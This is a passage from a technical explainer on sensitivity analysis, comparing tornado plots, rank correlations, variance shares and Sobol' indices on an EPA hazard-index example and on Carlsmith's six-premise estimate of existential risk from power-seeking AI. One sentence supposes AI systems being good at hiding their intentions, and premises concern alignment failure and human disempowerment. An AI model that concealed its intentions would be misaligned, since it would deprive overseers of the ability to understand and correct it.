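The result is 1 for any starting value, any size of change and any values of the other inputs. More generally, EPA notes that every factor in the numerator of a purely multiplicative equation has a ratio of exactly 1. Water intake has a ratio below 1 only because it multiplies one of the two exposure routes that the equation adds together. Its ratio equals that route's share of the total. When EPA dropped the soil route, water intake, absorption and exposure frequency all had ratios of 1.00. EPA concluded that the ratio is best for finding the dominant exposure route, not the dominant input. The ratio is more informative in models with powers or other nonlinear terms. If the output is proportional to the square of an input, a 5% increase in that input gives a ratio of 2.05.

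The six-premise model simply multiplies its six probabilities, so all six ratios are 1. Raising the probability of alignment difficulty by 5%, from 40% to 42%, raises the product from 5.1% to 5.4%. Raising the probability of premise 6 by 5%, from 95% to 99.75%, has the same effect. But the first is a slight change of mind, while the second is a large one because it reduces the chance that the premise is false from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400.

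A better scale for changes of mind is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if a premise is true as if it is false doubles the odds, whatever they were before, so equally strong evidence moves every premise by the same distance on this scale. With P for the product, p for the probability of one step and L for its log-odds:

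```
L = ln[p / (1 − p)],  so  dp/dL = p × (1 − p)

ln P = ln p + (terms without p)

d(ln P)/dL = (1/p) × p × (1 − p) = 1 − p
```

A small shift in a step's log-odds therefore changes the log of the product by the shift times 1 − p, the probability that the step fails. The steps no longer tie, because the same shift has twelve times as much effect at a 40% step as at the 95% step (0.60 against 0.05).

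| Starting probability | Premises | Sensitivity ratio | Ratio if the input is the chance that the premise fails | Sensitivity per unit of log-odds | Product after doubling the odds of one premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 and 5 | 1 | −1.50 | 0.60 | 7.3% |
| 65% | 1 and 4 | 1 | −0.54 | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 5.7% |
| 95% | 6 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 5.3% |

The tie depends on how the questions are worded, so it is not evidence that the six premises matter equally. If Carlsmith had asked how likely each premise is to be false and subtracted the answers from 100%, the model and the result would be identical, but the ratios would range from −1.50 to −0.05, as the fourth column shows.

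The sensitivity score also distinguishes between the premises. Because all the ratios are 1, each premise's score equals its CV. Under the illustrative beta distributions, the CVs are 0.39 for the premises at 40%, 0.23 for those at 65%, 0.16 for the one at 80% and 0.07 for the one at 95%. But those distributions assume equal confidence in all six premises, so their CVs depend only on the means. Someone who was very sure of the 40% for alignment difficulty and very unsure of the 65% for timelines would get a different order.

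### Two charts with one name

A tornado plot has one horizontal bar for each input, sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, so the outline resembles a funnel. The usual kind shows output swings. Each bar runs between the output calculated with one input at a low value and the output with that input at a high value, while all other inputs stay at their base values. Six inputs need 13 calculations, two for each input and one for the base case, in which every input is at its base value.

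Frey, Mokhtari and Zheng (2004) call this procedure nominal range sensitivity analysis in *Recommended Practice Regarding Selection, Application, and Interpretation of Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, guidance written for the US Department of Agriculture. The base values are usually means or medians. By convention, the low and high values often enclose 95% of an input's distribution, but analysts may choose other ranges.

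The chart that EPA called a tornado plot in 2001 shows rank correlations instead of output swings. These correlations measure how steadily the hazard index rises or falls with each input across the 5,000 draws. Every bar starts at zero and can extend as far as 1 to the right or −1 to the left. The longest bars are for the fraction absorbed from water (0.67) and water intake (0.60), and the bar for body weight extends left to −0.23. The chart doesn't show how much the hazard index would change if a worker drank another liter a day, which a chart of output swings could show in units of the hazard index. Frey and colleagues use the name for both kinds of chart. One of their tornado graphs shows output swings for *Listeria* in deli salad, and another shows correlation coefficients for the growth of *E. coli*.

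### Moving every premise by ten points

A tornado plot for the six-premise model needs a range for each premise. Suppose the analyst lowers and raises each probability by 10 percentage points, except that premise 6 starts at 95% and can rise only to 100%. The vertical line marks the base result of 5.1%.

```
                                Product of the six premises

3. Alignment difficulty (40%)       ============|=============   3.9% to 6.4%
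5. Disempowerment (40%)             ============|=============   3.9% to 6.4%
1. Timelines (65%)                      ========|========        4.3% to 5.9%
4. High-impact failures (65%)           ========|========        4.3% to 5.9%
2. Incentives (80%)                       ======|=======         4.5% to 5.8%
6. Catastrophe (95%)                       =====|===             4.6% to 5.4%
```

Ten points is a quarter of 40% and about a tenth of 95%, so the same step has a larger proportional effect on a smaller probability. The order therefore runs from the lowest of Carlsmith's six probabilities to the highest, regardless of what the premises are about, and doesn't show that alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the crucial uncertainties.

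The order also changes when the analyst starts from someone else's numbers. If the analyst moves each of Kokotajlo's probabilities up and down by 10 points, again stopping at 100%, disempowerment drops from joint first place to fifth. He gave disempowerment 95%, and its bar runs from 39% to 46%. He gave alignment difficulty 75%, and its bar runs from 38% to 49%. The two men disagree about how likely disempowerment is, but the plot makes them appear to disagree about how much the premise matters.

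### Using the range of actual disagreement

Equal steps are a poor choice if people are much less sure of some premises than of others. The answers of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers provide a rough alternative. The next table keeps Carlsmith's base case and changes one premise at a time to a low and a high value from the reviewers' answers. It first uses the lowest and highest answers, then the third-lowest and third-highest. Some reviewers skipped a premise, so each premise has between ten and twelve answers. Three answers in the form "less than" or "more than" count as the stated limit.

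| Premise | Lowest and highest answers | Product | Third-lowest and third-highest answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5%, 95% | 0.1% to 12.2% | 20%, 80% | 2.6% to 10.3% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.1%, 95% | 0.01% to 12.2% | 30%, 75% | 3.9% to 9.6% |
| 1. Timelines | 10%, 99% | 0.8% to 7.8% | 30%, 85% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10%, 95% | 0.8% to 7.5% | 40%, 90% | 3.2% to 7.1% |
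| 2. Incentives | 20%, 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% | 50%, 80% | 3.2% to 5.1% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.1%, 98% | 0.01% to 5.3% | 70%, 98% | 3.8% to 5.3% |

Disempowerment and alignment difficulty still rank highest, now with better justification because the reviewers disagreed widely about them. Their low base values also still give each percentage point more weight. With the narrower ranges, disempowerment moves clearly ahead because its answers span 60 points, compared with 45 for alignment difficulty. Its swing is then 7.7 points, up from 2.6 in the ten-point plot.

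The order at the bottom of the table is less stable. Premise 6 has a wider swing than incentives when the extremes are used, but the smallest swing of the six with the narrower ranges. Almost all of this change comes from Anonymous 2, who may have misread the premise. The narrower ranges are the better guide here, because in a plot based on extremes the most unusual respondent determines the length of a bar.

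The plot shows which disagreements would change Carlsmith's total the most if one side persuaded the other, but neither version shows how far each premise might be from the truth.

### What changing one input at a time leaves out

One-at-a-time testing does not show what happens when several inputs change together. In the hazard index example, the test starts from the central values, where the index is 0.29, and moves each input in turn to its high-end value.

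| Input moved to its high-end value | Hazard index |
|---|---|
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.48 |
| Water intake | 0.45 |
| Exposure frequency | 0.41 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.31 |
| Soil intake | 0.30 |
| All five together | 1.09 |

No single change brings the index even halfway to the benchmark of 1, but all five together push it above 1. Adding up the five separate increases would give an index of only 0.78. The difference comes from interaction between the inputs. For example, the equation multiplies the amount a worker drinks by the fraction absorbed, so raising both increases the worker's intake of the chemical by more than the sum of the two separate increases.

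The same thing happens in the six-premise model. When all six probabilities rise by 10 points (5 points for the last), the product is 12.7%, about twice the highest value in the ten-point plot. When all six fall by 10 points, it is 1.6%. Adding the six separate decreases to the base case gives −0.2%, which is impossible for a probability.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, put the objection in geometric form. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, set out the argument step by step. Treat each input as one dimension and scale its range to a length of 1, so that all possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube. The base case is at the center. Moving one input to either end of its range leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner, and all such points lie on the sphere that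 just fits inside the cube. The sphere holds about half the cube's volume in three dimensions. In n dimensions the fraction is:

```
Fraction = π^(n/2) / [2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1)]

n = 3:   π / 6      = 0.52
n = 6:   π³ / 384   = 0.08
n = 10:  π⁵ / 122,880 = 0.0025
```

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and for n = 6 its value is 3! = 6. With six inputs, the sphere holds about 8% of the possible combinations, and the tests cover only six straight lines through its center. They reach none of the 64 corners, where every input is at one end of its range. With ten inputs, more than 99% of the combinations lie outside the sphere, which Saltelli (2016) compares to "total blindness" about how the model behaves when every input can vary.

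That warning is fair for a large computer model whose behavior nobody can predict from its equations, but it is too strong for the six-premise model. Anyone can calculate the result at a corner by multiplying six numbers, and raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25 whatever the other premises are. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time testing for linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The six-premise model meets that condition on a log scale, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The problem for this model is that people reading the chart see swings in percentage points around one base case and may mistake the longest bar for the full range of possible results.

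Changing one input at a time can also produce unrealistic combinations when inputs depend on each other. In EPA's example, holding body weight at an average value while varying skin area from its minimum to its maximum produces very unlikely body proportions. EPA suggests letting such inputs vary together. Similarly, a forecaster who learned that AI systems were good at hiding their intentions would probably raise their estimates of both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and neither bar alone would show the combined effect.

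### Why people still use these plots

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, although their abstract puts the share of deficient papers at 42%. Only 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model. In medicine and economics, researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo analysis, then ignored the draws and varied the inputs one at a time to make a tornado plot. They could have made scatter plots from the simulation they already had.

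The method is popular for good reasons. It takes little computation, and when only one input has changed, any change in the output must come from that input. A reader without statistical training can check any bar by hand. ITRC's *Model Sensitivity Analysis Fact Sheet* (2026), guidance from a US coalition that advises environmental regulators, still presents the method as the simplest approach, requiring only a spreadsheet.

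That fact sheet's example also shows the method working well. The model, BioVapor, predicts how much benzene from contaminated groundwater reaches the air inside a building. ITRC raised and lowered its inputs by 20%, one at a time. Raising soil porosity multiplied the predicted concentration by more than six, and lowering it divided the concentration by about nineteen. Changing the foundation's thickness had no effect. Because BioVapor does not simply multiply its inputs together, equal percentage changes had very different effects, and an investigator could use them to decide which soil measurements were worth paying for.

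The same table rates water in the soil-filled cracks of the foundation as "not sensitive", but the test never changed this input. Its default value was zero, so a 20% change left it at zero. Readers should therefore be cautious about the table's ratings. ITRC itself warns that several inputs went outside their normal ranges and that the ranking can change with the range and the index an analyst chooses.

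Frey and colleagues recommend the method mainly for screening. In their earlier case studies, inputs that looked unimportant in a simple screening test usually looked unimportant in a more refined analysis too. That supports using a tornado plot to set aside minor inputs, with a second method as a check, but it gives less reason to trust the plot's ranking of the major ones.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest a less flattering reason for the popularity of these tests. Varying every input at once may produce a wider range of results than the people who commissioned the model want to see. An easy remedy is to add a bar to the plot that shows the range when all the inputs move together. In the ten-point plot of the six-premise model, that bar would run from 1.6% to 12.7%, more than four times the length of the current longest bar.

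## What do rank correlations measure?

A Monte Carlo analysis varies every input at once, so its stored draws contain information that one-at-a-time tests miss. Each draw pairs a set of input values with an output, and an analyst can check which inputs tend to be high when the output is high. A rank correlation measures that tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. Common simulation software calculates it automatically, which helps explain why it appears in so many risk assessments.

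### Scatter plots and two coefficients

The simplest way to search the draws is a scatter plot, with one dot per draw, the input on the horizontal axis and the output on the vertical axis. The dots gather around a line or curve if the input has a strong effect, and form a shapeless cloud if it has little. EPA plotted 250 draws from the hazard index example. The index rose clearly with water intake, and a straight line accounted for 47% of its variation, compared with well under 1% for soil intake.

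Comparing dozens of plots by eye is slow, so analysts usually summarize each one with a coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. With X for the input, Y for the output, and X̄ and Ȳ for their averages over all the draws:

```
r = Σ (X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / sqrt[ Σ (X − X̄)² × Σ (Y − Ȳ)² ]
```

A draw increases the numerator when its input and output are both above average or both below. The formula multiplies the input's distance from its average by the output's distance from its average, so a draw far from both averages has a large influence.

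Spearman's coefficient uses ranks instead of values. The smallest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the analyst applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. The result is 1 whenever the output always rises with the input, however curved the relationship. If no two values are equal, the formula simplifies. With d for the difference between the two ranks in a draw and n for the number of draws:

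```
r_s = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n³ − n)
```

The table shows five draws of the hazard index. The first two are the workers from the start of the example, and the other three are invented in the same way.

| Draw | Water intake (L/day) | Hazard index | Rank of intake | Rank of index | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.84 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
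| 4 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. It is lower because worker 4 drinks a fair amount but absorbs only a quarter of the chemical in the water. Pearson's coefficient for the same five draws is 0.94, almost entirely because worker 2 is far above average on both measures. Without worker 2, Pearson's coefficient would be −0.43 and Spearman's −0.40.

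Five draws are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to describe the model. Even when an input has no effect, random sampling will rarely give it a coefficient of exactly zero. In *Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Helton and Davis (2000) approximate the standard deviation of this noise for large samples as 1 divided by the square root of n, the number of draws. That is about 0.014 for 5,000 draws. For five draws it is close to 0.5, so a coefficient of 0.30 is almost no evidence of an effect.

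### Allowing for the other inputs

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients measure the output's relationship with one input at a time, while the other inputs also vary. The other inputs add scatter to the output, and some may be correlated with the input being examined, either by chance or because the analyst specified the correlation. Two extensions, both mentioned in the glossary of EPA's 1997 principles, address this.

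Standardized rank regression predicts the rank of the output from a weighted sum of the ranks of all the inputs. The ranks are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so an input's weight is the number of standard deviations by which the output's predicted rank changes when that input's rank rises by one standard deviation and the other inputs stay the same. The regression therefore corrects for correlations between inputs. Helton and Davis tested the same method with raw values instead of ranks, on a model that adds three independent inputs whose ranges are in the proportion 1 : 3 : 9. In a sample of 100 draws, the regression gave the correct coefficient for the smallest input, 0.105, while the Pearson coefficient was 0.066 because of small chance correlations among the inputs.

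Partial rank correlation removes the effects of the other inputs from both the input being tested and the output. The analyst predicts the ranks of each from the ranks of all the other inputs, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. This corrects for overlap among the inputs and for the scatter that the other inputs add to the output. It therefore measures how tight the relationship is, not how much the output moves. In the sum of three inputs, all the partial correlations were 1.00, even though one input's range was nine times another's.

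For independent inputs, the two measures have a simple relationship. Let b be the standardized coefficient and R² the share of the variation in the output's ranks that the regression on all the inputs accounts for:

```
partial correlation = b / sqrt(b² + 1 − R²)
```

As R² approaches 1, the partial correlation approaches 1 (or −1) for every input that has any effect. Helton and Davis therefore caution that a large partial correlation does not imply a large contribution to the uncertainty in the output. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the partial correlations still rank them in the same order as the regression coefficients do.

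### EPA's results for the hazard index

EPA calculated both basic coefficients from its 5,000 draws. The last column below is an estimate from the formula above and is not in the guidance. It uses an R² of 0.92 and Spearman's coefficient for b, which is possible because the inputs are independent.

| Input | Pearson | Spearman | Partial rank (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water intake | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.90 |
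| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.92 |
| Body weight | −0.216 | −0.229 | −0.63 |
| Exposure frequency | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.51 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.109 | 0.149 | 0.47 |
| Soil intake | 0.061 | 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Exposure duration | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

These values are from EPA's table of results, but the accompanying text gives 0.603, the table's figure for water intake, as the Spearman coefficient for absorption from water. The text also places exposure frequency above body weight in the Spearman ranking.

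Water intake comes first on Pearson's measure and absorption comes first on Spearman's. EPA suggests this reflects the shapes of the two distributions. The lognormal distribution for water intake has no upper limit, and about one draw in a thousand is above 5.9 liters a day, more than six standard deviations above the mean. The fraction absorbed can't exceed 1, which is only three standard deviations above its mean. A worker who drinks 6 liters a day has a large influence on Pearson's coefficient, but Spearman's uses only ranks, and that worker ranks just one place above the worker with the next highest intake.

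Among most workers, absorption varies more than water intake. The 90th percentile of the fraction absorbed is about 4.8 times the 10th, compared with about 4.0 times for water intake. Since the hazard index multiplies these inputs, absorption affects the ranking of typical workers more, while a few workers who drink a lot of water have unusually high values.

Neither order is wrong, but an assessor concerned with the most exposed workers has reason to look at both. If the highest index in the simulation were 20 instead of 2, Spearman's coefficient would not change, because that worker would rank highest either way.

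Lower in the table, the 0.010 for exposure duration is noise, since that input has no effect on the index. Exposure frequency has a rank correlation of 0.17 but a partial rank correlation of about 0.51. A reader who saw only the partial rank correlation might think exposure frequency was a major input.

### Where rank correlations work and where they fail

Helton and Davis (2001) compared these measures in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, using functions simple enough that the right answer was known. Pearson's coefficient and ordinary regression did well on linear functions, and rank measures did well on monotonic ones, where the output never switches between rising and falling as an input increases. Both kinds did badly on non-monotonic functions, which needed tests for other patterns.

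The next table gives some results from their earlier report, all with 100 draws. R² is the share of variation that a regression accounts for. The table lists it first for regressions on the original values and then for regressions on ranks.

| Function | R², original values | R², ranks |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂⁴, inputs from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| x₁ + x₂⁴, inputs from 0 to 5, regression on x₂ alone | 0.75 | 0.98 |
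| Exponential of a weighted sum of six inputs | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Product of eight V-shaped factors | no useful regression | no useful regression |

Using ranks makes little difference in the first row, where the range is short enough for a straight line to fit fairly well. When the inputs run up to 5, x₂⁴ reaches 625 and curves sharply, and ranks remove most of the curvature.

In the V-shaped function, each factor falls as its input rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs as the input rises from 0.5 to 1. Neither Pearson's nor Spearman's coefficient detected any of the eight inputs, even when Helton and Davis increased the sample to 1,000 draws. A cruder test, which divides an input's range into five intervals and checks whether the average output differs between them, detected the two most important inputs with 100 draws.

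A similar pattern could occur in a model of AI risk. Suppose w is the severity of early AI accidents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two steps of the model depend on it. The probability of a later high-impact failure is w, because severe accidents are a sign of dangerous systems. The probability that people fail to contain that failure is 1 − w, because severe accidents also make them prepare. The probability of an uncontained failure is therefore w × (1 − w), which is 9% when w is 0.1, 25% when w is 0.5, and 9% when w is 0.9. Although w alone determines this result, its Pearson and Spearman coefficients are both zero, apart from noise, if w is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. This is because the rise in the result below 0.5 cancels the fall above it. EPA notes in its glossary that zero correlation does not establish independence, even though independent inputs have zero correlation.

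Helton and Davis describe an example of this problem in a model of gas and brine flow at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US disposal site for radioactive waste. One output was the pressure in the repository after 10,000 years, assuming someone drilled into it in year 1,000. Over 300 runs, a regression on ranks selected three inputs that together accounted for only 20% of the variation in pressure. It left out the borehole's permeability, which scatter plots showed to be the dominant input. Spearman's coefficient ranked permeability sixth and Pearson's ranked it tenth, but the test that compares average outputs between intervals ranked it first.

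The model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the 80% of the variation that the regression left unexplained must also have come from the inputs, in a form the regression could not represent. Ranks worked much better for another output of the same model, the total flow of brine from nearby rock layers, raising the R² from 0.50 to 0.87. A report that lists rank correlations should therefore also give the R² of the rank regression, so readers can judge how much of the model's behavior the coefficients describe.

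In *Statistical Analyses of Scatterplots to Identify Important Factors in Large-Scale Simulations*, Kleijnen and Helton (1999) recommend testing for increasingly complex patterns: first a straight line, then a consistent rise or fall, then shifts in the average output, then changes in its spread, and finally any departure from randomness. The fourth test is needed because an input can make the output much more variable without changing its average. When many inputs are put through many tests, some will appear important by chance.

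### Rank correlations for the six premises

The six-premise model is a good candidate for rank correlation. Raising any of the six probabilities raises the product, so with independent draws no input can have a U-shaped effect. The coefficients below use the illustrative beta distributions and can be approximated well without running a simulation.

Taking logarithms leaves every rank unchanged and turns the product into a sum. If each probability is roughly lognormal, its logarithm is roughly normal, and the calculation has three steps:

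```
variance of the log of one premise:     s² = ln(1 + CV²)
correlation of its log with the total:  r  = s / sqrt(sum of all six s²)
Spearman's coefficient:                 r_s = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)
```

The last line is a standard result for two quantities with a joint normal distribution. For alignment difficulty, the CV is 0.39 and s² is 0.140. The six values of s² add up to 0.414, so r is 0.58 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.56. For independent factors, Pearson's coefficient is exactly the CV of the premise divided by the CV of the product. That ratio is 0.72 here.

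| Premises | Mean | CV | Pearson | Spearman (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment difficulty and 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.56 each |
| 1. Timelines and 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 each |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A beta distribution is not exactly lognormal, but using the exact variances of the logs in the first step changes Spearman's coefficients by only about 0.01.

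Pearson's coefficient ranks the premises in the same order as the sensitivity scores, because each premise's score is its CV and its coefficient is that CV divided by a constant. The simulation therefore only puts the analyst's chosen spreads on a scale from 0 to 1, and provides no new evidence about which premise matters most.

The coefficients show that no single premise determines the result. Even with a correlation of 0.56, draws with a high value for alignment difficulty often have a below-average product because the other premises are low. The draws are possible values of one forecaster's probabilities, and the correlation is between one of those probabilities and their product, so 0.56 does not mean that difficult alignment and catastrophe tend to occur together in any set of observed cases.

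### Inputs that are fixed or correlated

Rank correlation, like any measure based on spread, gives a fixed input a score of zero, however doubtful its value is. In an AI model, this could happen to the most disputed premise. Suppose an analyst can't decide on a distribution for alignment difficulty and leaves it at 40%. Its rank correlation falls from 0.56 to zero, and the coefficient for disempowerment rises from 0.56 to about 0.70, although nobody has learned anything about either premise. The mean of the product is still 5.1%, so readers can't detect the change from the headline result.

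Correlation between inputs can do the opposite and make a minor input look important. The distribution for premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is so narrow that its rank correlation is only 0.11. Suppose that forecasters who think disempowerment likely also tend to think it would be catastrophic, so that the logs of premises 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.8. By the same approximation, the coefficient for premise 6 rises to about 0.53, level with alignment difficulty. Premise 6 itself still has very little effect on the product, but its coefficient is higher because high values of premise 6 now usually come with high values of premise 5.

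A standardized regression on the logs separates the two, and still gives premise 6 a coefficient of 0.11. That figure is more useful for estimating how much the product would change if only premise 6 changed, while the 0.53 is more useful for judging how much can be inferred about the product from the forecaster's answer on premise 6.

Regression coefficients become unreliable when two inputs are very highly correlated. In the waste repository model, the analysts assumed a rank correlation of −0.99 between the permeability and the compressibility of the surrounding salt. Helton and Davis report that permeability had a rank regression coefficient of 0.14 when compressibility was left out. Adding compressibility raised the coefficient for permeability to 0.51 and gave compressibility a coefficient of 0.37, but R² rose only from 0.869 to 0.872. When compressibility replaced permeability, its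 coefficient was −0.14, opposite in sign to its coefficient when both were included. The sample had almost no draws in which one input moved without the other, so the regression could not separate their effects. Before fitting a regression, Helton and Davis suggest keeping only one of a set of highly correlated inputs or transforming the inputs to remove the correlation.

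## How is the variance of the result divided among the inputs?

Analysts often report percentages labeled "contribution to variance", where variance is the square of the standard deviation, because a rank correlation of 0.56 doesn't measure how much of the spread in a result comes from one input. But different programs and guidance documents use that label, or a similar one, for different calculations, which can rank the same inputs differently.

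### Squared rank correlations

EPA's Superfund guidance, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), includes a chart that attributes 48.3% of the variance of the hazard index to the fraction absorbed from water and 39.5% to water intake. The percentages come from Crystal Ball, a spreadsheet add-in for Monte Carlo analysis, which squares each input's rank correlation and divides by the sum of all the squares:

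```
share = r_s² / (sum of all r_s²)

fraction absorbed from water:  0.666² / 0.920 = 48%
water intake:                  0.603² / 0.920 = 40%
```

The squares add up to 0.920 before scaling. Because EPA drew the inputs independently, a regression on ranks would account for about 92% of the variation in the ranks of the hazard index. The other 8% comes from effects that the regression can't represent, such as interactions between inputs. Dividing by 0.920 spreads this 8% over the inputs in proportion to their scores, so readers of the chart can't see that any variation was unexplained.

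An error of 8% matters little, but the scaling also hides larger errors. In the waste repository model, a regression on ranks accounted for only 20% of the variation in pressure. Scaling the contributions to add up to 100% would have inflated each one about fivefold and left the dominant input ranked sixth.

The percentages also describe the variance of the ranks, not of the hazard index itself. Oracle says in its Crystal Ball documentation that the result is "only an approximation and is not precisely a variance decomposition". According to Lumivero, its rival program @RISK uses the name "Contribution to Variance" for a sequential method. A report that gives such percentages should therefore name the calculation as well as the software.

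### The relative partial sum of squares

EPA also describes a measure based on regression, the relative partial sum of squares (RPSS). The analyst fits a regression of the output on all the inputs, removes one input, fits the regression again, and records how much explanatory power the regression has lost:

```
RPSS = 100 × (RSS_all − RSS_without) / TSS
```

TSS is the total squared variation of the output around its mean, and each RSS is the part that a regression accounts for. EPA advises checking that R² for the full regression is close to 1, because the method can't attribute variation that the regression misses to any input. RPSS values are not scaled to add up to 100%, so readers can see any shortfall.

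For independent inputs, RPSS equals the square of Pearson's coefficient, apart from sampling noise. EPA did not print RPSS values for the hazard index, but squaring its Pearson coefficients gives about 41% of the variance for water intake and 34% for absorption from water. The Crystal Ball chart has these two inputs in the opposite order. All the inputs together account for about 85% of the variance.

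RPSS can make an important input look trivial, because a correlated input can take its place in the regression. In the waste repository model, for example, removing salt compressibility from the regression lowered R² by only 0.003.

### Sobol' indices

Variance-based indices, also called Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', do not assume that the output changes linearly with the inputs. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a package that approximates slow computer models, explains these indices in terms of how the best estimate of the output changes as someone learns the values of the inputs.

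Suppose the model contained only premises 3 and 5, each with a mean of 40%. The best estimate of their product is 16%. If the forecaster settles on 55% for premise 3, the estimate rises to 22%, so the main effect of that value is 6 percentage points. Settling on 55% for premise 5 alone also adds 6 points. If both are 55%, the product is 30.25%, which is 2.25 points more than the 28% obtained by adding both main effects to 16%. This excess is an interaction, because neither premise produces it alone.

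If the inputs are independent, the variances of all the main effects and interactions add up exactly to the variance of the output. Each input then has two indices:

```
first-order index = Var[ E(Y | X) ] / Var(Y)

total index = E[ Var(Y | every input except X) ] / Var(Y)
```

E is an average, Var is a variance, and the vertical bar again means "given". The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned X's true value. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X. It includes all the interactions that involve X, so the total indices usually add up to more than 100%. The statistics program JMP calls these indices "Main Effect" and "Total Effect".

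An analyst can estimate the first-order index from stored draws by sorting them into narrow bands of one input, averaging the output in each band, and dividing the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. This works even for U-shaped and hump-shaped relationships, which correlations can fail to detect. In the example where the probability of an uncontained failure is w × (1 − w), the rank correlation of w with the output is zero, but its first-order index is 100%.

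The next table compares the measures for the hazard index, in percent. The first three columns come from EPA's simulation, and the last two are exact calculations from the input distributions.

| Input | Squared rank correlation, scaled | Squared rank correlation | Squared Pearson correlation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction absorbed from water | 48.3 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 32.4 | 45.2 |
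| Water intake | 39.5 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| Body weight | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Exposure frequency | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Soil intake | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Exposure duration | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 100 | 92 | 85 | 85 | 116 |

The exact columns use a soil concentration of 200 mg/kg. EPA probably ran its simulation with that value, because the printed value of 90 mg/kg would give a first-order index of 0.2% for absorption from soil, well below the simulation's 1.2%.

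The first-order indices leave 15% for interactions. Most of that, 11% of the total variance, comes from the interaction between water intake and absorption.

### Exact shares for a product

For the six-premise model, a short derivation gives the indices without any simulation. Let Y be the product of independent inputs, with m for the mean of one input, c for its squared CV, and M for the product of all the means. P is the product of (1 + c) over all the inputs. The average of an input's square is m² × (1 + c), and averages of independent factors multiply, so:

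```
E(Y²)  = M² × P
Var(Y) = M² × P − M² = M² × (P − 1)
```

Given a value of one input X, the best estimate of Y is X × M / m. The variance of X is m² × c, so:

```
Var[ E(Y | X) ] = (M / m)² × m² × c = M² × c

first-order index = c / (P − 1)
```

For the total index, hold all the other inputs fixed and call their product R. The variance that remains is R² × m² × c. The average of R² is (M / m)² × P / (1 + c), which gives:

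```
total index = [c / (1 + c)] × P / (P − 1)
```

The first-order index is the square of the Pearson coefficient from the last section, so only the total index is new information.

Under the illustrative beta distributions, c is 0.150 for each premise at 40%, 0.054 for each at 65%, 0.025 for the one at 80% and 0.005 for the one at 95%. P is 1.513. The first-order index for alignment difficulty is therefore 0.150 / 0.513, or 29%. The last two columns of the table below repeat the calculation with a much wider distribution for premise 3. All values in the table are percentages.

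| Premise | First-order | Total | First-order, premise 3 widened | Total, premise 3 widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 29 | 38 | 58 | 76 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 29 | 38 | 12 | 23 |
| 1. Timelines | 10 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 2. Incentives | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Interactions | 15 | – | 20 | – |

Crystal Ball's method would give alignment difficulty about 34%, because it has no separate entry for interactions.

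When the variance falls by some percentage, the standard deviation falls by a smaller one, because it is the square root of the variance. If the forecaster settled on a value for premise 3, the variance of the product would fall by 29% on average, but its standard deviation would fall only from about 3.7 percentage points to 3.1.

### How one vague judgment comes to dominate

In the widened version, alpha + beta for premise 3 is 1 instead of 9, and the mean is still 40%. About 30% of the draws are below 10% and about 13% are above 90%. This distribution could represent the view of a forecaster who suspects that alignment will be either quite easy or very hard and is unsure which.

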